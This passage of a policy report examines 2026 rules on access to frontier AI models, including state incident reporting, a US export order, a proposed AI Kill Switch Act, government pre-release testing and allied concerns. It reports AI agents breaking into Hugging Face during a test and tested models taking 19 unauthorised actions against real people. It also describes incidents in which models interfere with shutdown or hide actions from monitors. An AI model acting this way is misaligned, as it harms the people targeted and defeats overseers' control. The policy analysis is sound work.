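| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
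| Risks from internal use | Summaries to the state | Assessments to the state | Summaries to the state, normally every three months |

The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), developers there have only 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

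The public will learn little from the reports on internal use. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that New York exempts them from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised, combined information about incidents. The reports may also reach officials late. Less than four weeks passed between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release, so a quarterly summary could arrive after customers already had such a model.

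None of these duties specifies who should get access to a model. Illinois comes closest by requiring developers to publish a model's intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A developer could meet that duty by disclosing that only approved organisations may use a model, without explaining why it denied a particular hospital access.

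The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. It does not require a yearly audit, but the EU's AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model and bring in independent experts to evaluate it. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel stresses that these powers have a published legal basis. Since August 2026 the EU has also been able to fine developers and restrict a model's access to its market, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. The EU could therefore keep a model out of Europe, but the Act has no procedure for deciding which European companies may use it. The Act applies mainly to models placed on the EU market, so it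 is a less certain check on models that developers keep for their own research.

### Orders to cut off access

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos or Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. It also reports that another developer announced the same day that, at the government's request, it was releasing new models first to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters on 30 June that Commerce had lifted the controls on both Anthropic models.

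The legal basis for the order was weak. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreign person. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export control. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the department withdrew the controls 18 days after imposing them, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

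Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The letter Anthropic received gave no specific details of the security concern. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over these models but no coherent legal framework for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's summary in *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

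The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop the system, end users' access to it, and suspend any account that they or the Secretary of Homeland Security had identified as a risk. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

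The Secretary could order a company to take these steps after finding that a serious incident had occurred. These incidents include a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage that nobody intended. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and also go to a federal appeals court, but asking the Secretary would not suspend the order. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

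The bill would let the government name users to cut off, but not users to give access to. It also might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents left the controlled environment, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

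Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. It was still pending in August, when Lieu urged Congress to pass it before the end of the year.

### How governments test models before release

In the United States, CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed almost two years later, according to an article reposted on longform.social. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, as Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* explains.

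President Trump added a second route on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, uses classified tests to decide whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence, so the government cannot use it to block a release.

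The White House presented the detailed framework to leading AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covered. Most of what is known comes from people familiar with the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, although a source told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined either condition. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports that open models are exempt.

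Thirty days is long for outside testing, since Apollo Research had three days with Astra. Nolan also cites an Axios report that the framework limits employees' access to a model during the review. If so, this is a rare government limit on internal use. But the government reportedly told companies to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, so staff may already have used them for months.

Britain's AISI also tests models before release and sometimes with reduced safeguards. Anthropic involved it in testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch. AISI ran out of time to finish some of its tests of Astra. Like CAISI, it depends on developers' cooperation and can't block a release. Nolan reports that in July, AISI tested models with internet access and without key cyber classifiers, and they took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI is now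 building stronger network controls and real-time monitoring.

### Models for the government's own use

The US government also wants these models for its own work. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, directs agencies to make the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay". It gives defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so they can quickly adopt models from several companies. It also calls for a range for testing AI in national security work, if funding is available.

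The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a model their missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects operations from the sudden withdrawal of a model, but it also weakens the supplier's main safeguards, which are suspending an account, tightening a classifier or halting an agent. If a government user misused a model, or the model itself began unauthorised actions, the supplier might need the government's approval to intervene. Agencies would need their own monitoring and someone with authority to act on an alert at any hour.

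Hurel recounts a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department over the use of Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government then designated the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance, but the privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only pays lip service to civil liberties.

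Little public evidence shows how governments use restricted models. OpenAI gave one of its specialised models to American and British government testers, but this is evidence of evaluation more than of everyday use. CISA reportedly had no access to Mythos Preview in April. Executive Order 14409 asked CISA to help federal agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order also required a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, which could help if it reduces duplicate reports to maintainers.

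In July the White House launched the Gold Eagle Initiative, which brings government and industry together on cyber defence. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) welcomes the initiative but says it has not solved the problem of access for defenders. He is chief technology officer of a company that sells AI planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges the company's commercial interest in the rules he proposes.

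### What allied governments want

Allied governments want assurance that an American order won't suddenly cut off their access, as the June order did. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian soon after that order. According to Hurel, they did not discuss it, and the meeting produced no firm commitment on access.

A government that can't count on access has reason to develop its own model or use an open-weight one. Hurel points to a British industry group that plans a "fully sovereign" model and to Singapore's national programme, which builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Either choice would reduce dependence on Washington but might leave the country's defenders with less capable models.

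Conner also asks whether the secret US framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to American models. The United States would also lose the benefit of AISI's testing, which found a weakness in Astra that OpenAI's own test had missed.

### Proposals for common standards

In the United States, the NSA director currently sets the threshold for a covered model and decides whether a model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The paper also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, publish criteria for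 trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

Hurel wants standards that companies and governments in several countries could share. These would set out who may have access, to which abilities and for how long, and what recourse an excluded organisation has. She takes most of her principles from ordinary computer security, such as giving people only the access their task requires and ending it when the task is finished. By that test, the government should explain why it needs a model for 30 days and whether it gets more than the cyber abilities it is supposed to assess. Since formal standards take years, she suggests starting with a common vocabulary and published criteria.

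Britain's plan is broader and less detailed. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks could expose weaknesses in a restricted-access programme, but none of the four subjects covers who should be admitted to one. OpenAI's November call for safety checks at shared thresholds also mainly concerns when development may continue. The American proposal would help a rejected hospital most directly, because the hospital could compare its application with published criteria.

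### Whether companies or governments should decide

One argument for letting companies decide whom to admit is that they can act quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their access tiers several times in 2026 as new models appeared, and legislators would have struggled to keep up. Companies can also see how customers use a model and close an account within minutes. Government control, by contrast, could be arbitrary. The June order is good evidence of this, because it shut out both foreign and American defenders over a bypass that Anthropic considered minor. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favours light regulation, told Nolan that the secret framework amounted to a "de facto licensing regime".

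Government approval could also put smaller AI companies at a disadvantage. Nolan reports that customers may prefer models the government has reviewed, even if nobody requires them to. A company that helped write the rules would then have an advantage over one that hadn't seen them.

The case for public rules is that admission is too important to leave to companies with a financial interest in the result. A security firm rejected by Anthropic or OpenAI cannot appeal to an independent body. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, published by Tech Policy Press, compares this area with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish criteria and keep records that courts can eventually review. For similar reasons, Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in Congress, wants a civilian agency to oversee advanced AI.

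Published rules could also protect developers. Without them, Hurel argues, each developer has to negotiate with the government alone, and one that depends on public contracts will find it hard to refuse a request. A common standard would give that developer a basis for refusing.

Much of the disagreement disappears if governments regulate the criteria and companies continue to handle applications. A regulator could require each developer to publish its criteria, explain rejections and offer an independent appeal, while the developer checked identities and removed abusers. The explanations would sometimes have to be brief, since a full one could teach a criminal how to pass. Appeals would need to be quick, because a comparable open-weight model may already be available by the time a defender wins a six-month appeal.
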